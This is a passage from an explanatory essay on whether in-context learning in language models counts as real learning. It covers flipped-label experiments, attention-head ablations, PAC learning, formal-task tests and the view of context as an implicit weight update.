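*Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* reports the opposite result for even smaller models. Seven models with roughly 1 to 1.5 billion weights all scored higher when given consistently flipped demonstrations, and most gained more with more demonstrations. But the test answers were flipped too, so on a two-class task, a model that is 70% accurate zero-shot would start with a score of about 30%. If the flipped demonstrations just made its answers random, its score would rise to 50%, a gain of 20 points. A gain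 therefore shows that the demonstrations weakened the prior, but doesn't show that the model learned the reversed mapping.

### Longer prompts and newer models

The base Llama is still falling steeply at eight demonstrations, so the obvious next test is a longer prompt. Agarwal and colleagues tried hundreds of demonstrations in *Many-Shot In-Context Learning* (2024). Liu cites the paper as showing that many demonstrations can overcome biases, but Krishna Kumar cites it as showing that smaller models still struggle to override the meaning of labels.

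Both descriptions could be right, if long prompts are enough for large models but not for small ones. Bigelow and colleagues' personality questions give some indirect evidence about small models. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at first assigned low probability to the answers of a psychopath or a narcissist. As it saw more demonstrations of such answers, the probability rose slowly, then sharply, and levelled off before 128 demonstrations. The same model ended at 47.4% in Krishna Kumar's test, so that test's short prompts may explain some of its difficulty. But answering in character doesn't require a model to reverse the meaning of a label, which could be harder.

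How well a model learns flipped labels also depends on the task. Bornschein, Lyle and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation*, swapped the answers "yes" and "no" in puzzles that ask whether a series of steps leads back to the starting point. Gemma-2-27B did very poorly when it had only demonstrations to learn from, and much better after fine-tuning. It had to solve each puzzle and then reverse the answer, which is harder than relabelling a review whose sentiment is obvious.

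There seem to be no published flipped-label tests on the flagship models of 2025 and 2026. PaLM-540B and text-davinci-002 date from 2022, and the later tests described here used open models with at most 70 billion weights. *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt* (Qiu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested newer open models, including Qwen3.5 and Gemma-4, but changed the inputs and kept the labels correct. The PaLM results suggest that a stronger model would follow flipped labels more readily, but the Flan-PaLM results suggest that instruction tuning could reduce this tendency. It isn't clear which effect would be larger in a current model.

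## Whether picking up a new mapping counts as learning

A large model that answers "bar" for good reviews and "foo" for bad ones is following a mapping it almost certainly never saw in training. Pan and colleagues count this as task learning. But they caution that the model may be matching the pattern in the prompt to concepts from pretraining, in which case task learning could be an advanced form of task recognition.

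This is plausible for "foo" and "bar". Web text contains many keys and codes in which arbitrary symbols stand for familiar categories. A model that has learned this pattern only has to infer which distinction the symbols mark and which symbol goes with each side. The earlier Bayesian calculations treated reversed labels similarly, as another concept with a low prior probability.

It is less plausible that a model had already stored the mapping in Wei and Zhou's test, which used lists of 16 numbers and a hidden weighted sum. Even if each of the 16 weights could take only ten values, there would be 10¹⁶ combinations, far too many for a model to have stored one by one. The model may still have recognised the kind of problem and applied a general fitting method from training. But a statistics program also has its fitting method built in, and people still say that it learns the slope of a line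 from data. If applying an existing method counts only as recognition, it's hard to think of a learner that does anything more.

It seems more useful to ask whether a model retrieves a mapping that it stored in training or works one out from the prompt.

### Retrieving and inferring in small networks

Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, studied this question using training data they fully controlled. They trained two-layer transformers (small versions of the networks behind language models) to predict sequences from Markov chains, in which the probability of each next state depends only on the current state. Each chain had ten states and its own table of probabilities, and they varied the number of chains in the training data.

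A network can predict such a sequence by identifying which training chain it came from and retrieving that chain's probabilities, or by counting how often each state has followed the current one so far. Suppose a network was trained on two chains, and state B follows state A 90% of the time in one and 10% of the time in the other. It is then given a sequence from a new chain, in which B has followed A 36 times out of 60. A network that counts would give B a probability of about 60%, while one that retrieves would pick the closer training chain and give B 90%.

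Networks trained on few chains ended up retrieving and failed on new chains. Xie and colleagues' small network, trained on only five concepts, similarly failed on new ones. Networks trained on many chains learned to count and predicted new chains about as well as the data allowed. Networks trained on an intermediate number of chains learned to count at first but switched to retrieval with more training.

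Gibson and colleagues also found that the two methods use different internal circuits. They replaced the signal on one connection at a time with an average and measured how much the prediction changed. In the counting networks, the second layer located earlier occurrences of the current state and identified what came next. In the retrieving networks, it combined information from the whole sequence into a summary of the chain, which later parts of the network used to look up the probabilities.

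So retrieving and inferring can be different processes, at least in small networks. The separation isn't perfect, because a simplified version of the retrieval circuit could also handle new chains under some conditions. The experiments also can't show which process a language model uses for a given prompt, although the many-chain case seems the closer comparison because web text is so varied.

Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024) found in *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning* that task recognition and task learning compete during language model pretraining, and that stronger competition goes with worse in-context learning. This is some indirect evidence that the two abilities are distinct, since competition would be a little surprising if one were just a finer version of the other. But two closely related abilities could also compete for the same weights.

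### Separate attention heads in language models

Yang and colleagues looked for recognition and learning in language models with 3 to 34 billion weights. They focused on attention heads, the parts of a transformer that carry information from one position in the text to another. Llama3-8B, their main model, has 1,024 heads. Each head adds its output to a running internal state, and the final state determines the probability of each possible next token.

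They gave every head two scores. The recognition score measures how strongly the head's output points towards the label words as a group, such as "positive" and "negative". The learning score measures how strongly the output favours the correct label over the others, relative to the recognition score. They then removed the top 3% of heads on each score, about 30 heads in Llama3-8B, and tested the model on seven datasets with eight demonstrations per prompt.

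| Heads removed | Answers that were one of the task's labels | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nearly 100% | Normal |
| Top recognition heads | About 20% | Very large drop |
| Top learning heads | About 10% lower than normal | About 30% lower than normal |

Without the recognition heads, the model mostly stopped answering with a label, whereas without the learning heads it still gave labels but more often chose the wrong one. The two sets of heads overlapped little, so finding the label set and choosing from it seem to be largely separate processes.

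Under Yang and colleagues' narrower definition of recognition, a head that favours the correct label purely from the prior still gets a high learning score, so the score doesn't separate the prior from a new mapping. The learning heads attended most to the new input, while the recognition heads attended more to the labels in the demonstrations. One would expect roughly this pattern if the learning heads were using prior knowledge to classify the review, although earlier layers could already have passed them information from the demonstrations.

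When they used numbers as abstract labels, removing the learning heads still hurt accuracy, so these heads do more than promote particular words. But this test is limited, because a model has to judge whether a review is favourable whatever symbol it uses for the answer. The numbers were also not very abstract, since 0 always meant negative sentiment and 1 always meant positive. This matches the association from pretraining that Pan and colleagues took care to avoid.

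In another test, they scrambled the letters in the demonstration texts, and removing the learning heads made almost no difference. These heads therefore depend on readable demonstrations. But scrambling the reviews also makes it harder to recognise that the task is about sentiment, so the result doesn't show that the heads use the pairing of inputs and labels. Shuffling the correct labels among intact reviews would be a cleaner test.

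A test with flipped labels could settle the matter, but the result is ambiguous. Removing the learning heads raised accuracy, and the description of the test doesn't specify whether accuracy was measured against the true labels or the flipped ones. If it was the true labels, the heads had been following the reversed mapping, which would be task learning in the full sense. If it was the flipped ones, the heads had been pushing the model back towards its prior. Yang and colleagues' explanation, that flipping invalidates the original mapping these heads capture, fits the second reading better.

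### Strict and broad definitions

Even if a model infers a new mapping from the prompt, people can disagree about whether to call that learning. Min and colleagues offered two definitions. Under the strict definition, a model learns a task if it captures the input-label correspondence in the demonstrations. Under the broad one, it learns if it adapts to the kind of inputs, the set of labels and the format, and so predicts more accurately.

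A pure recogniser can meet the broad definition, so nearly any improvement from demonstrations counts as learning under it. The strict definition excludes pure recognisers, but large models at least partly meet it when they follow flipped or abstract labels. Unlike the standard definition in computer science, neither specifies how accurate the model must be, or on which new inputs.

### Probably approximately correct learning

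Leslie Valiant introduced probably approximately correct (PAC) learning in 1984. A learner receives examples drawn at random from some distribution P, with labels given by an unknown rule that belongs to a known class of rules. It then picks a rule *h* of its own. The error of *h* is the probability that it gives the wrong label to a new input, also drawn from P. A class of rules is PAC-learnable if, for every rule in the class and every distribution P, a learner with enough examples can achieve

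```
Probability( error(h) ≤ ε )  ≥  1 − δ
```

Here ε is the largest error that counts as "approximately" correct, and "probably" means that the learner must stay within that error with probability at least 1 − δ. The number of examples and the running time must also not grow too quickly as ε and δ get smaller.

A simple case shows how this relates to recognition. Suppose there are H possible rules and the learner picks any rule that fits all *m* examples. A rule with error above ε fits one random example with probability less than 1 − ε, so it fits all *m* with probability less than e^(−εm). The chance that any such rule survives is therefore below H × e^(−εm), which is at most δ if

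```
m ≥ (1/ε) × ( ln H + ln(1/δ) )
```

With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, about 76 examples are enough to choose among 100 familiar rules, and about 400 are enough for 10¹⁶ rules. The definition treats both as learning, though picking a known task from a short list is the easier case.

Wies, Levine and Shashua (2023), in *The Learnability of In-Context Learning*, applied PAC learning to language models. They assumed that pretraining text is a mixture of tasks that are not too rare and are different enough to tell apart. They also assumed, as in the standard definition of PAC learning, that the demonstrations and test inputs come from the same distribution. They proved that a model pretrained well enough on this mixture gets close to the lowest possible error after a moderate number of demonstrations. Xie and colleagues' earlier proof covered only the limit of infinitely many demonstrations.

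As in Xie and colleagues' account, the proof relies entirely on task recognition. The odds in favour of the true task grow exponentially with the number of demonstrations, even with randomly flipped labels, because the rest of the text identifies the task. Wies and colleagues conclude that in-context learning in this setting is more about identifying a task than learning it. Their model would therefore pass a formal test of learning but fail Min and colleagues' strict one. Wies and colleagues leave open what happens with tasks that were not in pretraining.

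### A stricter test with formal tasks

De Wynter argues that in-context learning is mathematically a form of learning, because PAC learning places no limits on how the learner works. One can treat the model and its prompt together as a learner that takes in examples and labels new inputs. But a program that always answered "yes" would also fit this description, so experiments are needed to tell whether a model keeps its error low.

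The definition de Wynter uses is also stricter than standard PAC learning, which tests the learner on the distribution its examples came from. Here, the learner sees examples from one distribution, P, and must then do well on inputs from any other distribution, Q. De Wynter nevertheless presents this as a rewording that leaves the original framework unchanged.

No method can meet the stricter demand in general. One of the tasks is to decide whether a string contains the sequence "abcabb", and the most unusual test strings were more than five times as long as the ordinary ones. The intended rule fits a set of short demonstrations, but so does a rule that gives the same answers for short strings and the opposite answers for long ones. A learner can choose between the two rules only by relying on a prior preference, such as one for simple rules.

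The experiments used nine tasks built from formal languages and similar puzzles. Eight had yes-or-no answers, such as whether a string has an even number of zeros or whether a list of moves solves a maze. The ninth asked for the final balance in a vending machine. The inputs used as little natural language as possible, so that models would have to rely on the demonstrations. De Wynter tested GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Mixtral 8x7B and Phi-3.5 MoE with up to 100 demonstrations, collecting 1.89 million predictions per model.

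Accuracy rose with more demonstrations, and average accuracy was mostly highest at 50 to 100, though the two vending-machine tasks peaked at 5 and 10. De Wynter also trained conventional methods, such as decision trees and small neural networks, on five of the tasks. Since 5% of the labels were deliberately wrong, a perfect learner would score 95%.

| Task | Best average across language models | Best conventional method |
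|---|---|---|
| Contains "abcabb" | 94% | 87% |
| Vending-machine balance is correct | 81% | 84% |
| Even number of zeros | 80% | 95% |
| Stack operations give the stated result | 73% | 72% |
| Second half reverses the first | 61% | 72% |

The comparison is slightly unfair to the language models, because the conventional methods had a training set of 2,000 examples. The models nearly solved the "abcabb" task but did only slightly better than chance at spotting reversed strings, and they averaged 16% at best on the vending-machine sum. Some of the low scores reflect formatting rather than learning. For example, with two demonstrations and no instructions, the average on the even-zeros task was 16%, far below chance, largely because answers in the wrong format counted as errors.

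One result suggests that the models took the rule from the demonstrations. When de Wynter replaced the instructions with random words, accuracy started low but came close to its normal level with more demonstrations. A model that needed a description to identify the task should not have recovered, although the models could still have recognised some of these well-known puzzles from the demonstrations.

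Accuracy fell as the test inputs moved further from the demonstrations. The decline was steepest with chain-of-thought prompts, which have the model write out its steps before answering. It was more than three times as steep as with demonstrations alone. De Wynter concludes that in-context learning is a form of learning but not a robust one. That may be too harsh as a general conclusion, because average accuracy for most prompts varied by only about a point across the test sets, and the conventional methods also got worse on unusual inputs in every task except even zeros.

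The four models date from 2023 and 2024. De Wynter left out reasoning models, which produce a chain of thought by default, and expects them to do better but remain inconsistent across tasks. The scores are therefore a poor guide to what current models can learn from a prompt.

### The objection that nothing is retained

Someone who accepts all these results might still refuse to call this learning, because the model retains nothing once the prompt is gone. A person who learns a code from a dozen examples can usually use it later. De Wynter notes that cognitive theories of learning in psychology measure retention as well as success, and that some other theories require storing knowledge and retrieving it later, which in-context learning doesn't do.

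PAC learning has no such requirement, and neither do some ordinary learning methods. The k-nearest-neighbours method, one of those in de Wynter's comparison, labels a new input by finding the most similar stored examples and copying their most common label. Deleting those examples removes everything the method learned, yet it is a standard machine learning method. A saved prompt plays much the same role for a language model as the stored examples do for k-nearest neighbours. The objection is stronger against the claim that the *model* has learned something than against the claim that the model and prompt together have.

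Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, offer a different reply, which is that context acts like a temporary change to the weights. In a transformer, the output of an attention layer passes into a small network whose first step is to multiply it by a table of weights, W. Write A(x) for the attention output when the model reads only the token x, and A(C, x) for the output when it also reads a context C. Removing the context and changing W by the following amount leaves the result the same:

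```
ΔW = W ( A(C, x) − A(x) ) A(x)ᵀ / ‖A(x)‖²
```

For an example with single numbers, suppose the weight W is 2 and the attention output is 3 without the context and 4.5 with it. The context then raises the product from 6 to 9. Without the context, a weight of 3 would also give 9, so the context has the same effect as adding 1 to the weight. In real transformers, the bias, an added constant, must change too. Dherin and colleagues checked the full version on a ten-layer transformer. Using the context and changing the weights and bias instead gave results that agreed to about one part in a million.

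But this equivalence holds for any context. If a shopping list changed the attention output from 3 to 3.3, the list would be equivalent to a weight of 2.2 while teaching the model nothing about the task. Dherin and colleagues acknowledge that this holds for prompts without any task examples, and even for untrained networks. When de Wynter ran several of the formal tasks on a language model with random weights, the model got every answer wrong. Its prompts were also equivalent to weight updates, so the equivalence isn't by itself evidence of learning.

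Dherin and colleagues also show that one can write the updates as gradient descent, the method ordinary training uses to reduce error step by step. They point out that this is largely a matter of algebra, since one can write any sequence of changes that way. Better evidence comes from networks trained to fit straight-line relationships from examples in the prompt, where the implicit updates reduced error much as real fine-tuning did and changed the weights in similar directions. In a simplified network with specially chosen weights, the update was exactly one step of gradient descent on the prediction error.

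These results show that context can have the effect of a useful weight update, at least on one simple kind of task. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (2025) extends the theory so that researchers could apply it to models trained on language, but leaves that application for future work.

Fine-tuning also gives a model the same new weights for every input, whereas the exact update that matches a context is different for each token the model reads. Dherin and colleagues found that a single fixed update could approximate all of these updates in a one-layer network, and such an update could in principle be saved. Unless it is saved, the equivalent update disappears along with the prompt. The equivalence is therefore a reasonable answer to the objection that learning must involve a change in weights, but it doesn't answer the objection that learning has to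 last.
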